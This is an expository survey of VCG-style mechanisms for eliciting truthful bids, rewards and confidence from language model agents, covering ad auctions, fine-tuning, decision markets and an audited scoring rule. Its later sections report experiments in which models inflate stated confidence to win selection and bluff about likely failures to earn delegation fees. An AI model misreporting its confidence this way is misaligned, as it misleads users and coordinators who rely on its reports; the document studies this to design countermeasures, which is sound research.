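Scoring rules don't work for preferences, because there is no outcome to score them against. The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism instead charges each agent for the loss it causes the others. This makes truthful reporting a dominant strategy, and nobody has to verify the reports. But VCG elicits preferences, and most people who combine language models want to find out what the models know.

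### The rule and its proof

Let vⱼ(x) be the value that agent j reports for option x. The mechanism picks the option x* with the highest total reported value and charges agent i

$$t_i=\max_x\sum_{j\neq i}v_j(x)-\sum_{j\neq i}v_j(x^*).$$

The first term is the most total value the other agents could get if agent i did not participate, and the second is the total value they get when it does.

Suppose agent 1 values option A at 6, agent 2 values option B at 5, and agent 3 values A at 2. All other values are zero. A wins by 8 to 5. Without agent 1, B would have won and the other two would have had 5 between them instead of 2, so agent 1 pays 3. Without agent 3, A would still have won by 6 to 5, so agent 3 pays nothing. Agent 2 didn't change the result and also pays nothing.

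Agent 1 ends up with 6 − 3 = 3. It would pay the same 3 if it reported 100 or 4, and if it reported less than 3, B would win and it would get nothing. Agent 2 could make B win by reporting more than 8, but it would then pay 8 for an outcome it values at 5.

The general proof is short. If agent i's true value for option x is uᵢ(x), its payoff after the charge is

$$u_i(x^*)+\sum_{j\neq i}v_j(x^*)-\max_x\sum_{j\neq i}v_j(x).$$

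Agent i can't affect the last term, so it does best when the mechanism picks the option that maximizes agent i's true value plus the others' reported values. The mechanism picks that option when agent i reports honestly, so no lie can do better. This holds even if the other agents lie, but only if each agent acts alone, since a group can sometimes profit by lying together. The argument also doesn't settle what happens to the money.

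An honest agent's payoff equals the amount by which its presence raises the total reported value. The agent can't lose by taking part as long as none of the options has negative value to it.

As the formula shows, each charge requires finding the best option again with one agent left out, which is VCG's main practical drawback. *Supply Chain Coordination Mechanism Design* (Bergemann, van Ryzin and Li, 2026) applies VCG to software agents that plan deliveries for a retailer and its suppliers, where every charge requires solving a second planning problem. This is manageable for delivery plans, but much harder when the options are all possible texts.

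### Bidding for the next word

Most attempts to use VCG ideas with language models concern advertising, where the parties have money and know what they want. *Mechanism Design for Large Language Models* (Dütting, Mirrokni and colleagues, 2023) describes advertisers that each have a language model and want to influence a single text. In its example, a fictitious airline and resort share an ad for a holiday in Hawaii.

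Standard VCG would require each advertiser to put a value on every possible text, or even on every probability distribution over texts. Language models instead give probabilities for the next token (a word or part of a word). Dütting and colleagues point out that current models learn only to produce the preferred distribution, and that valuing every distribution is strictly harder.

They therefore ask each advertiser only for a bid and read its preferred distribution directly from its model. At each token, the auction can average the models' distributions, weighted by the bids. The theory assumes very little about preferences. If an advertiser's model gives two tokens probabilities of 60% and 40%, the theory assumes the advertiser prefers a 70–30 split to 80–20, because both splits favor the first token too much and 70–30 does so by less. It doesn't assume whether the advertiser prefers 50–50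 to 80–20, because those splits err in opposite directions.

The key requirement is that a higher bid never moves the result away from the bidder's preferred distribution. The weighted average satisfies this, but averaging the logarithms of the probabilities doesn't. If two advertisers' models both give one token 50% but split the rest 40–10 and 10–40 between two other tokens, the logarithmic average gives the first token 56%, which is more than either advertiser wants.

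The payment is a version of the second-price rule. Suppose advertiser 1's model gives a token 80%, advertiser 2's model gives it 20%, and advertiser 2 bids 1. The token's probability is 20% if advertiser 1 bids nothing and 50% if it also bids 1. The program draws a random number and finds the smallest bid at which advertiser 1 would have got the token with that draw. If that bid is 0.5 and advertiser 1 bid 1, it gets the token and pays 0.5. It pays nothing if the token would have come up even if it had bid nothing, or if the token doesn't come up.

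Advertisers have no stated valuations, so they have no "true" bid to report. But if an advertiser valued each percentage point of movement towards its preferred distribution at the same fixed amount, its best strategy at each token would be to bid 100 times that amount, because the bid is a price for the whole token.

The assumption that the platform already knows each advertiser's model is harder to defend. An advertiser can easily gain by falsifying its probability for a single token, although Dütting and colleagues consider it implausible that an advertiser could usefully falsify its token probabilities. In the example with equal bids, advertiser 1 can raise the token's probability from 50% to 60% by claiming 100% instead of 80%. The effect on a whole ad is harder to predict, but an advertiser could probably get much of the benefit by prompting its model to promote the brand more strongly.

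Soumalias, Curry and Seuken (2024), in *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising*, also object that such an auction is easy to manipulate once advertisers can misreport their models. They add that an advertiser might pay for most of a sentence recommending cheap flights and then lose the bidding for the token that would have named it.

### Choosing among finished answers

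Soumalias and colleagues propose an auction called MOSAIC, which sells influence over whole answers and allows for advertisers that lie about their models. Each advertiser has a reward rᵢ(y) for every possible answer y. The platform wants high total rewards, but it also wants to stay close to its ordinary "reference" model, which writes for the user. It therefore tries to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_i r_i(y)\Big]-\tau\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

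where π is the distribution that the answer comes from, D_KL measures how far π is from the reference model's distribution, and τ determines how much that distance matters.

VCG requires finding the exact optimum over all possible texts, which is impossible in practice, and using an approximation can remove the incentive to be honest. Suppose agents 1 and 3 each value option A at 4, agent 2 values option B at 5, and the program saves time by picking the option with the highest single bid. If everyone is honest, B wins, even though A is worth 8 in total. If agent 1 claims 6, A wins. Agent 1 then pays 1, because the others would have had a total value of 5 without it and now have 4. Since it values A at 4, agent 1 gains 3 by lying.

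MOSAIC gets around this by solving a smaller problem exactly. The platform first has a model write M candidate answers. Each advertiser then reports its reward for every candidate, and the program draws one candidate with probability proportional to

$$\exp\Big(\frac{1}{\tau}\sum_i r_i(y)\Big)\cdot\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{gen}}(y)}.$$

The fraction corrects for the difference between the reference model and the model that wrote the candidates. As M grows, the result approaches the optimum over all texts.

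Soumalias and colleagues prove that honesty is a dominant strategy for advertisers with any set of candidate answers, however small. Generating more candidates improves the answers but isn't needed to make advertisers honest. They derive the payments from a more general theory, but the final payoffs are the same as under VCG applied to the candidate set. Each advertiser's expected gain is the amount by which its presence raises the platform's objective.

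Suppose there is one advertiser and two candidate answers, which would be equally likely without the advertiser. Only the first mentions its brand, and a mention is worth 1.10 to it. With τ = 1, an honest report raises the probability of a mention to 75%. The advertiser pays 0.13 and has an expected net gain of 0.69. If it claims that a mention is worth 2.20, the probability rises to 90%, but the payment rises to 0.37 and the expected net gain falls to 0.62. The advertiser pays even though it has no rivals, because its report shifts the answer away from the reference model.

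The experiments used Llama-2-7b, a small open model from 2023, on 50 user questions with 25 random seeds each. Each question had two advertisers, such as a company offering online music lessons and a shop selling instruments. Candidates from the reference model alone rarely mentioned the brands, so generating more of them didn't help the advertisers. When the prompt included short descriptions of the advertisers, four candidates came closer to the optimal distribution than twenty without the descriptions. Twenty candidates with descriptions almost matched the estimated optimum, but required about five times as much computation as an ordinary query.

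The truthfulness guarantee does not fully cover these descriptions. Honesty is optimal once the candidates exist, but advertisers can influence the candidates through the descriptions they write. Soumalias and colleagues compare this with search engine optimization and recommend descriptions that are factual and easy to check. The usual auction guarantee that nobody loses is also unattainable, because an advertiser may dislike the final answer even if it stays out. Soumalias and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee, that an advertiser with no negative rewards for any candidate does not lose in expectation.

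### Paying to influence training

Preferences can also be used earlier, while a model is being trained. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) considers groups that share one fine-tuned model, such as hospitals with different specialities. Each group reports its size and a reward model, which is a program that scores texts by how much the group likes them. The provider trains the shared model to maximize the total score, weighted by group size, minus a penalty for moving away from the original model.

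If the groups don't pay, lying almost always helps them. Suppose a group's true scores are 1 for its favourite kind of answer and 0.4 for its least favourite. If it reports 0.1 instead of 0.4, the resulting model will produce its least favourite kind less often. Sun and colleagues prove that a group can gain from some lie of this sort whenever its true scores differ and none of them is zero, whatever the other groups report.

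If the VCG charge takes the training penalty into account, reporting its scores and size honestly is a dominant strategy for each group. For common training penalties, any other truthful payment rule differs from this charge only by an amount that doesn't depend on the group's own report. The method requires an objective that adds up the groups' scores, so it doesn't work for a provider that wants to maximize the score of the worst-off group.

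With n groups, computing the charges exactly takes n extra training runs, each leaving out one group. Sun and colleagues suggest two shortcuts. The provider can use versions of the model saved during the main run, which requires no extra training but weakens the guarantee of truthful reporting, because those versions depend on the group's own report. It can also do a shorter run without the group, which keeps the incentive to report truthfully but may leave the provider owing the group money.

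They tested the charge with Llama-2-7b on two pairs of goals, such as harmlessness against humour. One group followed scripted lies, either inflating its size or exaggerating how much it disagreed with the other group. These lies made the model better for the group, but the charge exceeded the gain, and honesty gave the highest payoff in every case. This follows from the theorem, since the provider chose the best model from a finite set. The gain before the charge is more informative, because it shows that crude lies can benefit a group with real language models.

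### Accepting a small incentive to lie

Much of the work from 2025 and 2026 uses approximate versions of VCG and limits how much an agent can gain by lying. The limit follows from the proof above. An agent's payoff is the total value minus a term it can't change, so it can gain at most the difference between the best possible total and the total under honest reporting by lying. In the example with the highest single bid, this difference was 8 − 5 = 3, which is the amount agent 1 gained.

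Errors in measuring preferences have a similar effect. Sun and colleagues show that if the scores the provider uses differ from the reported ones by at most ε, a group with w members can gain at most 2wε by lying about its reward model. For a group of five and an ε of 0.01, the maximum gain is 0.1, while the model could be worth up to 5 to the group.

*Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) extends this approach to agents that never state their values. The mechanism estimates each agent's costs from its feedback, and how much an agent can gain from untruthful feedback depends on the size of the estimation errors.

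*Incentive-Aware Multi-Fidelity Optimization for Generative Advertising in Large Language Models* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the computation needed to search for good settings. In its example, a chatbot recommends restaurants in a food court. The platform decides how strongly each restaurant may influence the recommendations, and it can use the same settings for an hour or a day. It first tests many settings on short openings of answers, then generates full answers only for the promising ones. It reuses the same data to estimate what would have happened without each restaurant, which it needs to calculate the charges. Honest reporting is approximately optimal for each restaurant, and the limit on what a restaurant could gain by lying depends on the errors in both steps.

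In this system, a language model fine-tuned on a restaurant's marketing data estimates how much the restaurant likes each answer. A restaurant that wanted to lie would presumably supply misleading data.

### When one agent knows what another needs to know

All these mechanisms assume *private values*, meaning that how much an option is worth to one agent doesn't depend on what other agents know. This assumption fails when agents pool their knowledge.

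Suppose a company is deciding whether to launch a product. Agent 1 represents the sales team, which gains 3 from a launch whatever the demand. Agent 2 represents the factory, which gains 4 if demand is high and loses 4 if it is low. Only agent 1 knows the demand. A launch is worth 7 in total if demand is high and −1 if it is low, so the company should launch only if demand is high.

Agent 2 can't report its value for a launch because it doesn't know that value. The designer could ask agent 1 about demand, calculate agent 2's value from the answer, and then apply VCG. But if demand is low and agent 1 says it is high, the designer calculates a value of 4 for agent 2. The launch goes ahead, and agent 1 gains 3 and pays nothing. The proof of truthfulness no longer works because agent 1's report changes the value calculated for agent 2.

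Other payments based on reports don't solve the problem. Suppose agent 1's gain could be 1 or 3, and only agent 1 knows which. Agent 2 has nothing to report, and agent 1 will always pick the cheapest report that leads to a launch, so any such payment rule amounts to a single price for launching. If agent 1's gain is 1 and demand is high, the launch is worth 5 in total, so the price must be at most 1. If agent 1's gain is 3 and demand is low, the launch is worth −1, so the same price must be at least 3, which is impossible.

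In *Efficient Design with Interdependent Valuations*, Jehiel and Moldovanu (2001) prove that when agents' information has several dimensions, no mechanism can always choose the best option and make honesty even a Bayes-Nash equilibrium, except in special cases. Part of the reason is the same as in the example, where a single price can't extract both the demand and agent 1's gain.

Their main theorem covers a case that looks easier, with one piece of information and one payment for each option. Let a_A and a_B be the effects of agent 1's information about options A and B on its own values, and let S_A and S_B be the effects on everyone's total. A truthful and efficient mechanism requires

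$$\frac{a_A}{a_B}=\frac{S_A}{S_B}.$$

Payments must make agent 1 indifferent between A and B exactly when the two are equally good for the group. Suppose each unit of good news about either option raises agent 1's own value by 1, but raises the total by 2 for A and by 1 for B. The ratio of A's effect to B's is 1 for agent 1's value but 2 for the total, and because these ratios differ, no payments will work. With private values the ratios always match, because agent 1's information affects nobody else. They also match if the information affects everyone equally, but otherwise only by coincidence.

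The result is less severe when each agent's information is a single number. Jehiel and Moldovanu show that efficient, truthful mechanisms then exist if the options where the number matters more to the agent are also those where it matters more to the group. However, generalized VCG mechanisms for these cases usually don't make honesty a dominant strategy. According to *Efficient and Dominance Solvable Auctions with Interdependent Valuations*, these mechanisms also have many other equilibria, often inefficient.

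It's unclear how much the impossibility matters for language models. It rules out a mechanism that always chooses the best option, but a mechanism could still do fairly well. The theorem also assumes that agents' information is independent, whereas language models often share information and errors. Jehiel and Moldovanu suspect that correlation makes some truthful mechanisms possible, though known designs may need unlimited payments when the correlation is weak.

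Redundant information also helps. *Data-Driven Mechanism Design* (Bergemann, Bojko et al., 2024) discusses earlier work showing that agents can be truthful if no agent knows anything that the others don't collectively know. However, asking one more agent is least useful in this case.

### Paying on realized values

One remedy is to delay the payments until the agents have seen the results. *Mechanism Design with Interdependent Valuations* (Mezzetti, 2004) notes that the impossibility results implicitly assume agents can't observe how much they gain from the decision. In Mezzetti's two-stage mechanism, agents first report their information and the mechanism chooses an option. After experiencing the result, they report what it was worth to them, and each agent's payment depends on the values the others report.

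In the product example, agent 1 receives the amount agent 2 reports after the launch, or pays that amount if it is negative. If agent 1's gain is 3 and demand is low, lying leads to a launch and leaves agent 1 with 3 − 4 = −1, while honesty leaves it with zero. If its gain is 1 and demand is high, honesty leaves it with 1 + 4 = 5. Agent 1's payoff equals the true total, so it benefits from a launch exactly when the company should launch.

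The weak point is the second report. Agent 2's payment doesn't depend on what it reports about its own result, so it has no incentive to lie or to be careful. Even a slight preference for agent 1 to do worse would be enough to make it lie. Bergemann and colleagues also cite a later criticism by Jehiel and Moldovanu, who argued that agents' impressions of the results may be noisy and subjective.

Bergemann and colleagues replace the second report with data that the designer collects, such as clicks on an ad or follow-up questions to a chatbot. If the data eventually reveal the unknown fact, honesty is best for each agent as long as the others are honest, even if the agent learns what the others reported. If the data are noisy, honesty is generally only approximately best, but it gets closer to best as more data arrive.

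One of their examples connects VCG to the scoring rules for forecasts. Two agents must agree on a number, such as how many units to produce. Each wants the number to be close to an unknown quantity, here the demand, plus a personal bias θ. If both are honest, agent 1 expects to receive

$$(m-m_2)^2-\tfrac14(\theta_1-\theta_2)^2,$$

where m₂ is the best estimate of demand from agent 2's information alone and m is the best estimate from both agents' information. If agent 1's information moves the estimate by 3 units and the biases differ by 2, it receives 9 − 1 = 8. It earns money for improving the estimate and pays for pulling the decision towards its own preference. If the biases are equal, only the first term remains. This is the expected reduction in squared error, so the payment amounts to a proper score for what the agent's information adds.

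However, the data have to measure the right thing. Suppose one advertiser earns $10 per click and gets clicks from 1% of viewers, while another earns $5 per click and gets them from 4%. The second should win the ad space because it expects to earn 20 cents per viewer, compared with 10 for the first. But if the winner pays the other's value per click, the first advertiser can claim a click rate of 3%, win, and pay $5 for each click it actually gets. It makes 5 cents per viewer, and lying about its click rate doesn't raise the price it pays per click. To charge the correct amount, the platform would need the other advertiser's click rate, which it can't observe from an ad it didn't show.

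### Agents with nothing at stake

VCG is suitable for bids and reward models from agents that care about the result or act for someone who does, but not, on its own, for answers, forecasts or verdicts. A model that judges whether a statement is true usually has no stake in the group's conclusion, so its honest valuation of every option is zero, and a report of all zeros has no influence.

Using confidence in place of value makes the incentives worse. Suppose one model reports 0.9 for "true" and two others report 0.6 and 0.4 for "false". "False" wins by 1.0 to 0.9. Without the model that reported 0.6, "true" would have won by 0.9 to 0.4, so VCG charges that model 0.5. The model gains nothing from the group choosing "false", so it would have done better to report zero. If these charges served as training rewards, models would learn to report zero confidence.

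A designer can give such a model a stake by rewarding it when the group is right, but this requires checking at least some of the answers. Zhou and colleagues do this by combining a VCG-style charge with a scoring rule and random audits.

When a model bids on behalf of a user, the user has a real valuation, but the theorem applies only if the model consistently bids according to it. *The Deterministic Horizon* emphasizes that a new prompt can change what a model values. In the sealed-bid VCG auction in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, some models bid more truthfully than others.

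## What happens when stated confidence decides which agent is selected?

Many systems let the most confident agent speak next, or pass on only the work of the most confident few. Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *What Confidence Routing Is Actually Doing*, audited a system of this kind on 4,181 olympiad mathematics problems. It ran three copies of the open model gpt-oss-120b, and the copy with the highest stated confidence spoke next. The agents' average confidence was 79%, but only 52% of their answers were right. Choosing by confidence gave a right answer 49.7% of the time, and choosing at random 49.0%. With Google's Gemma model, choosing by confidence did worse than choosing at random, by 5.6 percentage points on one set of questions and 11.2 on another.

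These agents weren't rewarded for speaking, so their overconfidence was probably unintentional, and such errors are fairly easy to correct. Jiang and colleagues replaced each stated confidence with the accuracy measured at that level on other questions, which cut the calibration error from 0.278 to 0.008. But this correction never reverses the order of two agents, so it does little to improve the choice between them. It also assumes that agents will keep reporting as before. Once agents benefit from being selected, they have a reason to inflate their confidence, and a proper scoring rule doesn't remove that reason.

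### Why a proper score fails at a cutoff

Suppose an agent believes its document has a 50% chance of being relevant. The coordinator has one place left, and the strongest rival for it reports 58%. The agent receives a Brier score with a weight of 1, and selection adds 0.05 points. If it reports 60%, it loses (0.60 − 0.50)² = 0.01 points of expected score but gains 0.05 from being selected, so lying leaves it 0.04 points better off. A report barely above 58% would lower its expected score by only about 0.0064 points.

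More generally, Zhou and colleagues show that overstating by d to get past the cutoff is profitable whenever

$$b>\eta d^2,$$

where b is the benefit of selection and η is the weight on the score. In the example, any overstatement of up to 22 percentage points is worthwhile, so every agent with a belief between about 36% and 58% gains by lying.

Increasing the weight on the score deters more agents from lying, but for any finite weight, some agents are close enough to the cutoff to profit from it. A weight of 8 is enough to deter the agent that believes 50%. An agent that believes 57% needs to overstate by only about one percentage point, which lowers its expected score by only 0.0001, so deterring it takes a weight of 500. Other smooth scoring rules have the same problem because the expected score is highest at the honest report and nearly flat around it. A small lie therefore barely lowers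 the expected score but can gain the agent the full benefit of selection.

Making selection gradual helps with this but creates another problem. If the coordinator approves an agent's work with a probability equal to its stated confidence, the agent's best report is 2.5 points above its belief for almost any belief, and the coordinator can subtract the difference. But the coordinator will also approve nearly a third of the work that has a 30% chance of being right. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (2026) argues that separating the agents worth approving from the rest requires approval to depend nonlinearly on the report, and that this distorts the reports. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) proves a related result, that a system whose agents earn more reward the more freely they can act unsupervised can't combine the best task performance, calibrated confidence and full autonomy.

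### How much models inflate their confidence

Zhou and colleagues used 200 web-search queries to test whether models exploit a cutoff. Six agents, two each from Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, competed for two places. Stated confidence rose by an average of 0.218, as noted earlier, and 95.8% of the agents that started below the cutoff crossed it. When the payoff also included a Brier score, the average rise fell to 0.070, but 51.6% still crossed.

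Even with the score, any lie that got an agent past the cutoff was profitable, because selection was worth 1 point in these experiments, as much as the highest possible score. The models lied less often than they could have, perhaps because they were reluctant to lie, did not know where the cutoff was, or had not worked out what a lie would earn. In a later test, the researchers showed agents their rivals' reports and the expected payoff of every possible report. Under the same score, 75.3% then crossed the cutoff, which suggests that missing information explained some of the earlier restraint.

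Reputation is a possible alternative to scoring. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) describes a game in which a model earns a fee whenever a user delegates a task to it. The user can find out whether the model would succeed only by delegating the task. Even when the researchers told the model its true chance of success on each task, it reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail. On real mathematics questions, where the model had to estimate its own chance of success, the game doubled the gap between its confidence and its accuracy from 0.096 to 0.192. When it reported at least 90% confidence, it was right 74.0% of the time in the game and 86.8% of the time outside it.

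Arghal and colleagues prove that honesty is not an equilibrium in the two-round version of this game. If the user believed the agent always reported honestly, she would blame every failure on bad luck, so the agent could bluff without harming its reputation. A sceptical user can discount the reports, but this recovers only part of her loss. The researchers estimate that 71% of the loss comes from information the reports no longer contain.

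### Deducting the benefit of selection

Economists faced this problem before it arose with language models. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) describes a mayor who asks a weather forecaster for the chance of rain before deciding whether to hold a ceremony in the park or rent a banquet hall. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner and gains if the mayor rents it. Boutilier proposes paying the forecaster a proper score minus whatever the forecaster gains from the mayor's decision. The deduction cancels the gain, so the forecaster's total equals the score.

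In the earlier example, the coordinator deducts 0.05 points from an agent that it selects. If the agent honestly reports 50%, it expects 0.75 points. If it reports 60%, it expects 0.74 points, because the deduction cancels the 0.05 it gains from selection. Without the deduction, it would expect 0.79 points from the lie.

Boutilier proves that every payment rule that guarantees honesty in this setting has this form. A designer who ignores the expert's interest can therefore only reduce the temptation to lie, for example by keeping the decision rule secret. Secrecy does no harm if the designer makes the deduction, because the expert needs only a promise that the designer will deduct the benefit of whatever decision follows.

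However, the deduction can drive experts away. Suppose the forecaster would gain $100 if the mayor rented the hall, and expects the mayor to rent it if nobody provides a forecast. The forecaster then does better by staying silent unless the score is worth at least $100. To guarantee participation, a designer may have to offer as much as the largest difference the decision could make to the expert. Boutilier recommends choosing experts who care little about the decision or want the same thing as the decision maker.

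The designer also has to know how much the agent gains. If the possible values of that gain span a range of width δ and the designer always deducts the lowest, the agent can gain at most δ by lying. Under the Brier score, an error of 0.01 in the deduction makes lies of up to 10 percentage points profitable. Boutilier points out that such lies matter only near the cutoff, where the decision maker is almost indifferent between the options. But the decision maker can still lose more than the agent gains. If an agent with a belief of 48% displaces a rival with a belief of 58%, the coordinator loses 0.10 relevant documents on average, while the agent gains less than 0.01 points.

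### When nobody sees the outcome of the other options

A mayor who uses a rain forecast to decide where to hold a ceremony will find out whether it rained, whichever place she chooses. But when a forecast is about the effects of the decision itself, only the chosen option produces an outcome. This can make lying profitable even for an expert with no stake in the decision.

*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes a company that uses a *decision market* to choose between solar and wind energy. Experts revise the market's forecasts for each option and earn points for improving them, but the company voids all forecasts for the option it rejects. The market currently gives solar a 2/3 chance of making a profit and wind a 2/5 chance. The last expert agrees about wind but thinks solar has only a 1/3 chance. If the expert reports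 this, the company chooses wind, and the expert earns nothing because they didn't improve the wind forecast. If the expert also claims that wind can't make a profit, the company chooses solar and never tests that claim, and the expert expects to earn 2/9 of a point for correcting the solar forecast.

Chen and colleagues prove that a decision market can make honesty strictly best only if every option has some chance of being chosen. The market must also divide each score by that chance. If the company has a 95% chance of choosing wind and a 5% chance of choosing solar, the market multiplies a score on solar by 20. Experts then expect the same reward as if the company tried both options. But the company must sometimes make an investment it believes is worse. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) suggests asking experts to forecast observable proxies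 for the effects instead, so that their scores don't depend on which option the company picks.

The problem is easier to solve if a coordinator of language models can check work that it doesn't use. For example, a document's relevance doesn't depend on whether anyone passes it on, so the coordinator can always select the most promising documents and choose at random only which ones to check.

### The Audited Pivot Scoring Mechanism

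The mechanism that Zhou and colleagues propose combines random checks with Boutilier's deduction, a VCG charge and a proper score. Agent i receives

$$T_i=-G_i-p_i+\frac{z_i}{\varepsilon}\big[x_i\,y_i+\eta\,S(r_i,y_i)\big].$$

The first term subtracts G_i, the agent's benefit from being selected. The second term, p_i, is the VCG charge, computed here by taking an agent's reported value to be its stated confidence times the value of its place.

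The terms in brackets depend on an audit. The platform audits each document with probability ε, whether or not it selected the document, and z_i is 1 if it audits agent i's document and 0 otherwise. Dividing by ε makes up for the missed audits. If the document proves relevant, y_i is 1 and the agent earns x_i, the value of its place in the selection, which is zero if it wasn't selected. This gives the agent a stake in whether its selected work is relevant. The last term is the Brier score S, weighted by η.

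In the running example, let the remaining place be worth 1. An agent that honestly reports 50% doesn't get the place and expects a Brier score of 0.75 points. If it reports 60% instead, it takes the place from the rival that reported 58%. The benefit of selection and the deduction cancel, which leaves an expected relevance credit of 0.50, minus a VCG charge of 0.58, plus an expected Brier score of 0.74, for a total of 0.66. Lying lowers the agent's expected total by 0.09 points, 0.08 from displacing a better candidate and 0.01 from the lower Brier score.

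The VCG part alone wouldn't reveal the agent's belief, because every report that leads to the same selection earns the same amount. In one of the researchers' test cases, an agent with a belief of 16.5% could have reported anything from 1% to 36% and earned the same amount. The Brier score breaks this tie because the agent expects its best score when it reports its actual belief.

Zhou and colleagues prove that, whatever the other agents report, an agent with belief q that reports r instead loses at least

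$$\eta\,(r-q)^2$$

in expected utility. Honesty is therefore a dominant strategy, and no other report is equally good. The proof adds together two facts that hold separately, that the VCG part never rewards a lie and that the Brier part penalizes it by the square of the misreport.

Boutilier's rule already provides the same guarantee, as the researchers acknowledge. The VCG part of the new mechanism adds a larger penalty for lies that change the selection. An agent one percentage point below the cutoff that lies to cross it loses about 0.0001 points under compensated scoring, but about 0.0101 under the new mechanism if the place is worth 1.

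A larger penalty is useful when agents can't calculate their best report exactly. If an agent's report earns at most δ less than the best possible report, the theorem implies that

$$|r-q|\le\sqrt{\delta/\eta}.$$

With η = 1, an agent that misses the maximum by 0.01 points could have a report that is off by as much as 10 percentage points. Guaranteeing an error of at most one percentage point would require getting within 0.0001 points of the maximum. Compensated scoring has the same bound, but under the new mechanism, fewer of the reports within a given distance of the maximum change the selection.

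### What models did when they saw the payoffs

The researchers tested both compensated mechanisms only on agents that had a tool listing the expected payoff of every allowed report. The tool didn't mark the best report, and each agent chose what to submit. Each agent also saw the other agents' reports and its own initial confidence, which serves as its "belief" in these results. The table covers the same 200 web queries.

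| Payment rule | Average distance from belief | Crossed the cutoff | Selection matched beliefs | Chose a best-paying report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Brier score | 0.325 | 75.3% | 0.0% | 78.3% |
| Compensated scoring | 0.007 | 2.1% | 92.5% | 93.7% |
| Audited Pivot Scoring | 0.014 | 0.8% | 85.5% | 86.7% |

Both compensated mechanisms removed most of the distortion, but the simpler one matched the belief-based selection more often, by 7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 12.5). Audited Pivot Scoring had a slightly lower Brier loss (0.403 compared with 0.412), and fewer agents crossed the cutoff. With roughly 800 agents below the cutoff, a crossing rate of 0.8% is about six reports, while the selection differed on 29 queries. Most of the mismatches must therefore have arisen among agents already above the cutoff, for example when the two selected agents swapped places.

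The experiment mainly tested whether models would pick the highest number from a list. They usually did, which led them to misreport under the plain score. The experiment doesn't show that a model would report honestly if given only a description of the mechanism.

### What an optimizer did with the same beliefs

In the remaining experiments, the models supplied the documents, diagnoses and initial confidence, and a program chose the report that maximized each agent's expected payoff. These replays measure the incentives each rule creates, not how models behave.

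On the web queries, the program's reports under the plain Brier score differed from the agents' beliefs by 0.354 on average, and the selection never matched the one based on beliefs. Under Audited Pivot Scoring, the average difference was 0.001 and the selection matched 99.2% of the time. The quality of the top five documents, on a standard ranking measure from 0 to 1, rose from 0.328 to 0.452. Using the beliefs directly would have given 0.453.

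The DeepSeek agents had the most accurate initial confidence, with a Brier loss of 0.138 compared with more than 0.5 for the Qwen agents. Yet the plain score distorted the DeepSeek agents' reports the most, by 0.668 on average. Zhou and colleagues caution that this doesn't mean DeepSeek is more strategic, because the size of the distortion also depends on how far an agent's belief is from the cutoff.

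The second set of replays used 50 faults in PostgreSQL databases. Six specialist agents ran diagnostic queries, exchanged findings over two rounds and then competed for two slots to have their diagnoses escalated. Replacing the plain score with Audited Pivot Scoring raised the success rate of the escalated diagnoses from 62.7% to 90.7%. For faults with two causes, the change raised the accuracy of the top-ranked diagnosis from 48.0% to 100%.

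The theorem already implies that a program that can find the best report will report honestly. Compensated scoring did equally well when the program calculated payoffs exactly. The replays add an estimate of the harm done by the plain score, though a selection benefit as large as the maximum score is a harsh test.

When the program's payoff calculations had random errors of about 0.05 points, the two compensated mechanisms differed in how often the selection changed: 18.6% of cases under compensated scoring and 11.2% under Audited Pivot Scoring. Compensated scoring matched the lower rate only when the researchers raised the weight on the Brier score to about 8. That would also multiply by 64 the part of the payment variance that comes from auditing the score.

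### Rare audits and misjudged benefits

Reducing the audit rate from 100% to 10% multiplied the variance of payments by 15.4 on the web queries and by 30.1 on the database faults. This variance doesn't affect the theorem, which assumes risk-neutral agents. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) points out that a rule can be proper for risk-neutral agents but not for risk-averse ones. Under the Brier score, a report closer to 50% makes the payment depend less on the outcome, so a risk-averse developer paid in money might submit reports that are too close to 50%. If the payments served as training rewards, the extra variance would probably slow learning.

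The mechanism is also sensitive to errors in the estimated benefit of selection. In a replay where the platform misjudged this benefit by 5%, the share of selections that matched the agents' beliefs fell from 100% to 46.5% under Audited Pivot Scoring and to about 15% under compensated scoring. Matching is a strict test, because swapping two almost equally good agents counts as a failure. Since the benefit was 1 point, a 5% underestimate leaves 0.05 points uncompensated, the same amount as in the running example. Under compensated scoring, this makes lies of up to 22 percentage points profitable again. The VCG charge reduces that limit to about 5 percentage points when the place is worth 1.

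Real platforms may find it hard to estimate the benefit even to within 5%. If selection brings a company new customers, the platform can only guess what they are worth. Zhou and colleagues exclude such outside benefits from their guarantee and leave collusion and budget balance to future work. They also assume that agents care only about the current round and finish their documents before stating their confidence, so the guarantee doesn't cover an agent that writes its document to impress the coordinator or the auditor.

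## Do language model agents tell the truth when truth is their best strategy?

Even when honesty is an agent's dominant strategy, the agent may not find it or follow it. People in laboratory experiments often misreport even when misreporting can't help them. Auctions and matching markets are good tests of whether language models do the same, because the experimenter writes each agent's true values or preferences into its prompt and can compare them with what the agent reports. This comparison is much harder when a model reports its confidence.

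### Does a changeable prompt break VCG?

A new prompt can change what a model values. *The Deterministic Horizon*, a doctoral thesis from the University of Hong Kong, presents a theorem that this breaks VCG because, for any payment scheme, some assignment of prompts makes lying profitable for at least one agent.

In the proof, an agent whose current prompt favors option A reports the valuation it would have had under a prompt that favors option B. Suppose the agent values A at 2 and B at 0 under its current prompt, and would value A at 0 and B at 4 under the other. The other agents together value A at 3 and B at 0. If the agent is honest, A wins, as it would have without the agent's report, so the agent pays nothing and gains 2. If it reports the other valuation, B wins by 4 to 3. The others lose 3, so the agent pays 3 for an option it values at 0.

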